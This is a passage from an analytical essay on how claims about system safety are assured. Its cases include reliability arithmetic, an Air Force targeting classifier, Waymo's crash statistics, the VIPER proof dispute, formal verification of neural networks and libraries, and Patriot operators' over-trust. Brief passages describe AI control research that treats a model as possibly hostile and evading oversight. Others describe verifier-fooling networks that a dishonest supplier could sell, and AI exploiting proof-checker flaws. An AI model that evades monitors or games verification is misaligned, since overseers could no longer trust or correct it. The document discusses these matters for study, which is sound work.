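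Khlaaf and West also argue that the looser vocabulary helps AI companies speed up military adoption. It may well have that effect now, but a wish to speed up adoption does not explain where the usage came from, because Leike and colleagues were writing about programs that move around a grid.

Alignment researchers can reply that a model's intent is itself a hazard, one that older safety methods never had to cover. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm, and a tendency to evade human control surely fits that definition. Khlaaf is right that alignment is not enough for safety, but goes too far in saying that it should not be considered part of safety at all.

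The reply also needs qualifying, because computer-security specialists have dealt with hostile intent for half a century. The Orange Book assumed that a program inside the machine might be working for an enemy, and aimed to protect secrets anyway. Researchers working on control at the AI Security Institute similarly assume that a model may be hostile. They restrict what it can do, have other models monitor it, and then use a "red team" to attack these safeguards. In the Orange Book's terms, they are trying to keep the model out of the trusted part of the system.

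The institute also borrows from safety engineering when it looks for ways people could lose control of an AI system. One of its methods is Leveson's analysis of control actions. Another is fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Khlaaf considers fault trees unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for random hardware failures, but recommends methods that look at the system as a whole.

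Khlaaf proposes that developers first describe the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and then assess its hazards under those conditions. This is hard for a general-purpose model, which people may use for anything from homework to choosing targets. The institute's control researchers make the problem manageable by focusing on one setting, the AI companies' computer systems, where a model might have access to sensitive code.

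A defence programme can do the same, because it knows roughly where its drone will fly and what the crew will do with the labels. It still has to assess that setting itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even well-run evaluations of a model are not enough to prevent harm where people use it. A classifier could still label a bus a truck even if it had no hidden aims.

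## From test results to reliability in use

Before a crew flies with a classifier, they need to know how often it will fail in service, which a test score does not measure directly. A test covers a limited number of trials under particular conditions, while service may last for years under changing conditions. Whether a good score supports a claim about reliability in service depends mainly on how rare failures must be and how closely the test resembles actual use.

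### What failure-free hours can show

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). Engineers who have watched it run for *T* hours without a failure can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

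e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

After 1,000 failure-free hours, testers can say only that the system fails less than about once in 333 hours. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, roughly what regulators want for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, they would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

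Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix it. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as researchers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about another 340,000 years.

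Alternatively, separate teams can write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of them should fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see it happen. They have good reason to doubt independence. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

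Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument in 1993, but asked how far testing should raise engineers' existing confidence. Strigini summarised the argument in a mailing-list message that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. For a claim of one accident in a billion hours, an airliner's flights before certification add almost nothing to the confidence its engineers already had.

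Testing can support more modest claims. With 600 failure-free trials, engineers could support the claim that the shutdown in the imaginary chemical plant fails at most once in every 200 demands, provided the trials resembled real emergencies. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least some cases. Because they can't do so in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

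### From accuracy to errors per hour

To compare a test accuracy with a safety target set per hour, engineers need to know how many decisions the system makes in an hour. For a classifier that is 99.9 percent accurate and makes ten decisions a second, the sum is

36,000 decisions per hour × 0.001 = 36 expected errors per hour

A required failure rate can also be converted into an accuracy score. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with ten inputs a second, and a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, can fail on only about three inputs in a million billion. That is an accuracy of 99.9999999999997 percent. Testers would need about a million billion images, all labelled correctly, to support that figure under the 3/*T* rule.

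A classifier that makes 36 errors an hour does not necessarily cause 36 accidents an hour. Successive pictures from a camera are nearly identical, so a classifier that gets one wrong will often get the next one wrong too. The average number of errors stays the same, but they come in clusters. This matters a lot if the surrounding system filters the labels, for example by acting only when three in a row agree.

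| | Errors independent | Errors in runs of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 36 an hour | 36 an hour |
| Separate incidents | About 36 an hour | 2 an hour |
| Incidents that pass the filter | About 1 in 28,000 hours | 2 an hour |

The filter removes almost every mistake if errors are independent, because the chance that any three labels in a row are all wrong is then 0.001³. It removes none if errors come in runs of 18, each lasting 1.8 seconds. Either pattern can produce a score of 99.9 percent, and testers who shuffle the pictures before scoring them cannot tell which pattern they have.

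A safeguard with different weaknesses would do better than this filter. If a radar caught 99 of every 100 incidents, one would get through every 50 hours, but only if the radar did not fail in the same conditions as the camera. Many of the remaining incidents might be harmless because nobody was about to act on the label. To estimate how often the system will hurt someone, engineers have to trace the errors through the whole system.

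Clustering also makes the test itself less informative. An hour of video contains 36,000 pictures but perhaps only a few dozen different scenes. A tester who treats every picture as a separate trial will calculate a margin of error that is much too small.

### The Air Force's targeting experiment

These calculations assume that inputs in service resemble those in the test. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program for which that assumption was wrong. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the talk.

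The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One reports that the program performed well under perfect conditions, but Simpson said that after the change it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Its confidence in its answers was still 90 percent.

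The 90 percent was the program's own stated confidence. Simpson described a calibration gap of about 65 percentage points between that confidence and the program's 25 percent accuracy. The article gives no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so these figures don't show how far accuracy fell.

That gap is worse for operators than a low score alone. If a unit had told its operators to check any label with a stated confidence below 75 percent, they would probably have checked few of this program's labels and accepted about three wrong labels for every right one.

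The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, though Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". Outsiders can't tell which of these made the system perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that systems become brittle in this way when too much of their data comes from one vantage point. Unlike carmakers, who can photograph more streetlights, the Air Force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so military developers increasingly train their systems on artificially generated images.

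Wording seems only partly to blame. Simpson used "accurate" for the share of answers that were right and "confident" for the program's own estimate, as a machine-learning engineer would. The headline called that estimate a "success rate", which many readers would take for a test result. No known requirement or decision was based on either figure, and Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. An agreed definition of accuracy would not have helped the program recognise missiles from above. But if developers had to state the sensor, angle and number of targets with every accuracy figure, a buyer could see that the first test did not cover the conditions in the second set of data.

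The public record supports little more than this. Defense One does not name the program, give the number of images or report what the Air Force did next. The "25 percent" could mean either that the program found a quarter of the missiles or that a quarter of its detections were right. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated the opening of the story in a news digest. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the target to a surface-to-air missile. The experiment is a clear example of a system failing outside its test conditions, but it does not show how often that happens.

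### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi company can gather evidence on the same streets where it carries passengers, so it avoids much of the Air Force's problem. But serious crashes are rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Using the 3/*T* rule with miles in place of hours, Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

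Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take far more driving. If they really caused 20 percent fewer deaths, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

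Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Jones objects to their assumption of a fleet of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, enough to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that size would already be in public use, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release the cars. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies as a step between testing and general release.

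Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since built up a record on that scale. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
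| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the most serious category, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, because the 95 percent upper bound on a count of three is only about eight. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, on average, were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar city streets.

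Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not support a separate claim about deaths, even though the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million. That requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Their human death rate also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

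A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed car for every 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed cars for both its own fleet and human drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's figures with the national crash rate would make its cars look much worse than they are.

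An average can also hide differences between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both Austin results can be true because they cover different periods and the institute also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt.

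Predicting future safety from this record is harder. Phil Koopman (2025), in another message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any software update or change in the surroundings could make earlier miles less relevant. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison. The cities it serves get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record therefore provides little evidence of how safe a new software version would be in a snowy town.

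Waymo tests each new version against set criteria to decide whether it is safe enough to release, and uses a safety case to justify this process. It uses its crash record afterwards to check whether the process worked, not to make the release decision.

Engineers usually have evidence about a car's safety besides its road miles, and using it can reduce the miles they need. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayesian statistics to combine road miles with what engineers knew beforehand. As a simplified example, suppose a car is either ten times as safe as human drivers or half as safe, and its engineers are 90 percent sure it is the safer kind. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be nearly 99 percent sure. If they had started at 50 percent, the same miles would bring them only to 89 percent.

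The method's weak point is the starting figure, because engineers may be too optimistic about their own design. Zhao and colleagues address this by assuming the least favourable case consistent with what the engineers can justify. Engineers can draw some of their initial confidence from simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, although such miles are only as informative as the simulator is realistic.

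### Weighting a test by the conditions of use

A defence programme is unlikely to have hundreds of millions of miles of experience with a new drone. It can still improve on a plain test score by estimating how often the drone will meet each condition. The imagined drone's classifier, at 95 percent in clear air and 55 percent in haze, was right 83 percent of the time overall. If the unit moves to a valley where 70 percent of the labels come in haze instead of 30 percent, the overall figure falls to 67 percent, although nobody has changed the classifier:

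0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 55 = 67

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this with thousands of conditions instead of two. They estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel the next input it meets in service. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that everything in it should have the same correct label.
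2. Use data from operation to estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Try many slightly different inputs from each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of occurring, and add up the results.

The trials within each cell resemble a robustness test, but Dong and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is correct. As they point out, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, since no change to the picture alters its answer, but it isn't reliable.

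The method was tried on a problem that Siemens Mobility had set, in which a classifier sorts points on a square. The classifier got 1.8 percent of ordinary test points wrong. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, the estimated error rate in use was 0.49 percent, which would still mean about 176 errors an hour at ten decisions a second.

Dong and colleagues also give an upper bound that is barely higher than this estimate. Their formula produces that bound only if the figures they label as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9 percent.

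Engineers can put the final figure into a fault tree for the whole vehicle, alongside the failure rates of its other parts. Dong and colleagues recommend counting only the mislabels that matter for safety, and then use "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably for the resulting probabilities. This doesn't affect the calculation, but someone who reads only the result could mistake it for a claim about the safety of the whole vehicle.

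Photographs are harder to handle than points on a square because the number of cells becomes enormous. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each photograph to its main features and test only a sample of the cells. They also assume that their data represent the conditions of use. They admit this may be untrue, because developers often collect equal numbers of each type of object, however common each type is in practice.

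The method's most serious weakness is how it handles cells with no data. Without a known correct label, it treats the classifier's most frequent label in that cell as correct. This works only if the classifier does better than chance in every cell. The Air Force's program might well not have met that condition. If its developers had only oblique views of single missiles, every cell showing several missiles from above would have been empty. The program's most common answer in those cells could easily have been wrong, and the method would then have counted its mistakes as correct. The method would also have given those cells almost no weight, so the estimate could have looked excellent until the second sensor's data arrived.

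## What a verified system has been shown to do

Testers learn little about inputs they have never collected. A formal proof can cover every input, including those no test would reach, so the word "verified" appeals to cautious buyers. Buyers, sellers and mathematicians have disagreed since at least the 1980s about what people can justifiably believe about a system described that way, and one dispute nearly went to trial in England.

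Suppose a small program in the imaginary chemical plant reads the reactor's temperature and closes the catalyst valve at 150°C or above. A formal proof about this program is a chain of logical steps, which a computer can check, ending in a statement of this form:

If *A*, then for every input *x*, *S*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

*M* is a mathematical model of how the program turns a temperature into a valve command. *S* is the specification, which defines the acceptable commands at each temperature. *A* is a list of assumptions, for example that nobody resets the computer halfway through. The proof covers every possible temperature, whereas a tester might try 1,000.

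In lecture slides, Harrison (2008) draws four boxes: the actual system, the design model, the formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof connects only the design model and the formal specification. If the plant's thermometer shows 140°C when the reactor is at 160°C, the proof still holds but the valve stays open. If the reactor becomes dangerous at 130°C, the specification is wrong, and engineers have to discover that by validation. Proofs for the Orange Book's class A1 left a similar gap between the design and the code.

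The proof-checking software could also be faulty. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this a small risk because a checker is a short program that people have verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is more concerned, noting that when people discuss new proofs in Lean, a popular proof language, they now consider whether an AI might have exploited a flaw in the checker. Most of the recorded problems, though, have come from the models and specifications, and from what people wrote about the proofs afterwards.

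### VIPER

In the 1980s engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie describes it as a response to fears that software or hardware might contain dangerous bugs. Nobody can test a microprocessor exhaustively. VIPER worked with 32-bit numbers, and there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of those, so testing addition alone would take nearly 600 years at a billion pairs a second.

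The designers kept the chip simple enough to analyse and planned from the start to have it formally verified. They described it at several levels of detail, each meant to implement the one above. Avra Cohn did part of the proof work at the University of Cambridge between 1986 and 1987, using a theorem-proving program called HOL. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) describes how far that work had got.

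| Level | What it describes | Connection to the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | What each instruction does to the memory and visible registers | |
| Major state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Formal proof complete |
| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder and arithmetic unit | Behaviour worked out formally, but comparison with the top level unfinished |
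| Gate-level design | The logic circuit | Checked by simulation, with no formal proof |

The completed proof did not show that VIPER's arithmetic unit worked correctly. Both of the levels it connected used the same expression for the unit, so Cohn never had to work out what the unit did. The proof would have succeeded even if the unit had subtracted when it should have added. Cohn wrote that on this basis alone nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified".

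The block model did include the arithmetic, and working out its behaviour took several million elementary steps of inference. But Cohn stopped before comparing the results with the top-level specification, for what she called practical reasons. Even a finished proof would not have covered what happens when an operator resets the chip, or when the chip times out waiting for a faulty memory. The top-level specification didn't mention these events, so Cohn had to assume that neither occurred. They might matter more than any others to someone designing a reactor controller.

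Cohn also found errors in the top-level specification and the major state model, none of which appeared in the manufactured chips. The manufacturer seems to have worked from different design documents, and was already building the chips when the Cambridge work began, so the chips could equally have contained errors that were missing from the models. Cohn herself swapped the names of two lines when turning the block diagram into logic. The faulty version produced plausible results for some time before she noticed the mistake, more or less by chance.

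A 1990 review for NASA by Computational Logic, a Texas company that specialised in such proofs, also concluded that the formal verification was incomplete and that mathematical proof connected only some of the levels.

### What the customers heard

The sales material contained much stronger claims. In December 1987, a month before it took a licence to exploit the technology, Charter Technologies of Worcester advertised VIPER as having "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". RSRE used the same wording on a registration form for a symposium. Another company claimed a proof for the gate-level design in a promotional article. Cohn wrote that this could be called a false claim, depending on what one means by "proven".

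Cullyer and Pygott (1987), in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor*, reported using formal mathematical methods to prove that the gate-level circuits conformed to the top-level specification. Pygott had checked the gates by a simulation method called intelligent exhaustion. There is a case for calling this a proof, because a circuit without memory has a finite number of input patterns, and trying all of them would settle the matter as firmly as any proof. If engineers try only some of the patterns, they need an argument that the rest can't behave differently, and the disagreement over VIPER is about how formal that argument has to be. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, concluded that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof".

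*User threatens court action over MoD chip* (1990) reported that Teknis, an Australian company and VIPER's first commercial user, was threatening legal action against the ministry and Charter for alleged misrepresentation. Teknis was building a control system for railway signals and crossings, and wanted assurances that the technology could do what its sellers claimed. Charter then sued the ministry, alleging that the claims about VIPER's proof had misled it too. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so the court never ruled on what counts as a proof.

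The word "proof" was at least part of the reason Charter invested and Teknis chose the chip for a level crossing. Both companies seem to have thought it covered the whole design, but the people who used the word meant a mixture of formal proof and simulation.

An agreed definition might not have prevented the dispute, because one may already have existed. Cohn records that VIPER's designers, like her, understood verification to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic. The advertisements did not reflect that understanding. A rule that every claim must name the level of the design it applied to would probably have helped more. If VIPER had been advertised as "proved to the major state level, checked by simulation below that", Charter and Teknis would have known what they were paying for. In April 1991 the ministry issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that distinguished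 a formal proof from a "rigorous argument", which may be only an outline of such a proof.

Stricter wording would not have changed the chip. VIPER is not known to have caused any accident, and Cohn, who disclaimed expertise in reliability, guessed that this sort of proof contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems compared with factors such as staff training and mechanical parts. The damage was commercial, and weak sales may have hurt Charter regardless of the advertising. Still, the wording mattered more here than it did for the Mars Polar Lander or the Air Force's targeting program, because the whole complaint was that the claim of proof exceeded what had been proved.

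### Bugs at the edges

Proofs have become far more complete since VIPER, and they seem to remove bugs from the parts they cover. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, in which several computers cooperate to store data or run a service. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

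None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, where such systems usually have subtle bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. So the proofs had worked, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code that testers could search. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for those parts that could detect 13 of the 16.

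Testing a file-compression program written in Lean produced a similar result in 2026. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the tester's finding that 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the application's code. The runs did turn up two bugs outside the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The other was in the code that reads the archive's table of contents, and kirancodes.me explains that nobody had verified this code. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes in size, and the program would crash trying to set aside that much memory.

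The title of the jmason.ie post is misleading if "this program" means everything a user runs, because the proofs covered only compression and decompression. Although a user who opens a malicious file doesn't care which part of the program crashed, the difference should matter a great deal to an engineer deciding what to test over the next month.

The Ethereum Foundation examined an announcement about the formal verification of SP1, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly, and listed what a reader has to trust. The list includes the official model of the processor, the tools that translated SP1's code into Lean, and the theorem statements along with any assumptions in them. If all of these are sound, the announcement means that *a number of* SP1's constraints implement the corresponding machine instructions. This more careful claim is useful, but much narrower than "SP1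 is verified".

### Collision avoidance and rounding errors

Nobody can write a full specification of what most neural networks should do, so researchers prove narrower properties instead. The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 small networks, totalling a few megabytes, to replace the table.

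In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of these networks. One is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Each network has 300 units that can be either on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the method rules out most of them without trying each one. It also found an input on which one network violated a required property, a result as valuable as the proofs.

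The property is narrower in the mathematics than it sounds in English. "Straight ahead" means within a few degrees, the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and both are flying above set speeds. The proof covers the infinitely many situations within those limits but none outside them, so it doesn't apply to an aircraft at 1,900 feet. It also doesn't show that the advice prevents a collision, which also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other aircraft does.

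Another weakness of proofs about neural networks is that they can assume exact numbers, while computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example. A computer working in double precision and rounding down calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0, because it cannot store the extra 1 in so large a number. If it subtracts before adding, it gets 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different hardware may add them in different orders. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic therefore proves something about a different network from the one that runs on the hardware.

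Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs on which a verifier had declared a network robust but the network, as actually computed, gave a different answer. They also built networks whose design and weights made another verifier return wrong results. A dishonest supplier could in principle use this method to sell a component that passes verification but behaves incorrectly in use.

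Their targets were claims of robustness, not the ACAS Xu proofs. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and they won't change the answer if a network satisfies a property by a wide margin. Verifiers can also allow for rounding. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes one that replaces single numbers with intervals wide enough to contain every result that rounding could produce, which takes twice the memory and more than twice the arithmetic. A buyer of the imagined drone's classifier should ask whether the proof allows for rounding, and whether it covers the version that runs on the drone's own chip, which may store numbers less precisely than the laboratory's hardware does.

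### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, formal proof was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work has historically taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

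The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. The libraries had 239 such entry points between them. Claude turned each test into a claim about all inputs and wrote a proof, which the proof checker Rocq then checked. For one entry point, the guarantee is this:

> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. This result assumes that the program is single-threaded and self-contained, has a fixed memory budget, and runs on a RISC-V processor and a Linux system that behave as the model describes.

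This result is strong because memory errors are among the most common ways for attackers to take over a computer, and no amount of fuzzing could rule them out for every input of that size. Keles points out that the proof also doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, because it concerns the compiled program.

The guarantee is also narrow. A decompression library that returned an empty file every time would satisfy it unless the original test checked the contents. The proof doesn't apply to the same library compiled for a laptop with an Intel processor, because the instructions are different, or to an application that calls the library through another entry point or from several threads at once. Where Claude had to fix bugs first, the proof covers the repaired version, and users who haven't updated may still have the bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации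 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the number of these bugs in the hundreds, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also describes a proof that does concern whether the output is right, which shows that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published standard.

Anthropic opens its post by calling for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs", which is much more than these proofs establish. But unlike VIPER's advertisers, it published the limitations in the same document, along with specifications it had failed to prove, and invited outsiders to check the work.

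Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have verified. Keles argues that the phrase did little harm when a proof took years and researchers' reputations depended on choosing a property worth proving, but that quick proofs remove this safeguard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a related point about a developer who had an AI model formalise an existing program, which led to 16 bug fixes. They regard the bugs as real and the method as excellent for finding more, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. An AI that writes both the model and the specification might describe what the code ought to do instead of what it does, and then prove that description correct. The Anthropic project avoids part of this problem by starting from the compiled program and existing tests. Tolmach and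 Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in concluding that specifications still need experts, but the VIPER errors also support that conclusion.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending proof from programs to what an AI system does in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm per year.

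The obvious objection is that the physical world is hard to treat this way. Cohn had already raised it about a single chip, writing that logical reasoning can apply only to descriptions of a device or an intention, and that no proof can show that the descriptions are accurate. Keles adds that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users. A database, for example, is easier to specify than a screen layout. A world model for an advanced AI would have to include the users themselves.

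Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't need to be exact. Its makers can use cautious assumptions that allow for what they don't know. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a safe fallback if they observe something the model had ruled out.

The chemical plant shows how this could work. Suppose the vessel is safe up to 200°C, the shutdown starts at 150°C and takes ten seconds, and the reactor never heats up by more than 4°C a second. Then the temperature can't pass 190°C before the shutdown is complete:

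150 + 10 × 4 = 190

The proof needs only an upper limit on the heating rate, not the detailed chemistry. If the plant switches to a chemical that heats up by 6°C a second, the limit no longer holds and the vessel could reach 210°C. A monitor that tracks the heating rate could raise the alarm before then.

The reply is convincing for the reactor because a thermometer can measure the danger and shutting down is safe. It works only partly for the drone. Engineers could plausibly prove that the drone stays within Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area, using its top speed, its turning circle and a cautious allowance for wind and navigation errors. But they couldn't prove that it never fires on a bus without a mathematical description of every way a bus can look to a camera, which nobody has.

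## The human operator in the assurance argument

Every proof rests on assumptions, and in a safety argument one of them is often about what people will do. If the operators of the imaginary chemical plant restored the cooling only half the time, instead of nine times out of ten, exactly the same equipment would allow a toxic release every 4,000 years instead of every 20,000:

1/10 per year × 1/2 × 1/200 = 1/4,000 per year

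Under Tate's conditions for trustworthiness, equipment can't be assured separately from its operators, because one condition is that the intended users dependably use the system correctly. This makes assurance harder, because a manufacturer can test one radar a thousand times, but crews get tired and change jobs, and the manufacturer usually neither recruits nor trains them. Officials accepted both the Patriot missile system and the Boeing 737 MAX partly because of what they expected the operators to do.

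### The Tornado

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a control van oversees the launch of interceptor missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, as the Tornado began to descend, the crew saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft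 answers automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous"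 operation, meaning that the battery was on its own. A reader used to Directive 3000.09 could easily take the word to mean that the computer chose the target.

The computer already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the IFF query was not an independent check on the computer's classification, though it may have looked like one. The same fault therefore helped to produce the wrong classification and removed the crew's best means of noticing the error.

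### Crews taught to trust the computer

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot training taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre. The general was worried by what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for these mistakes, but never tested whether they could.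 Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability", separate from the system's performance.

The engineering argument therefore depended on crews questioning the computer, but the Army was training them to trust it. Their training never included the test results that might have helped them recognise when to be suspicious.

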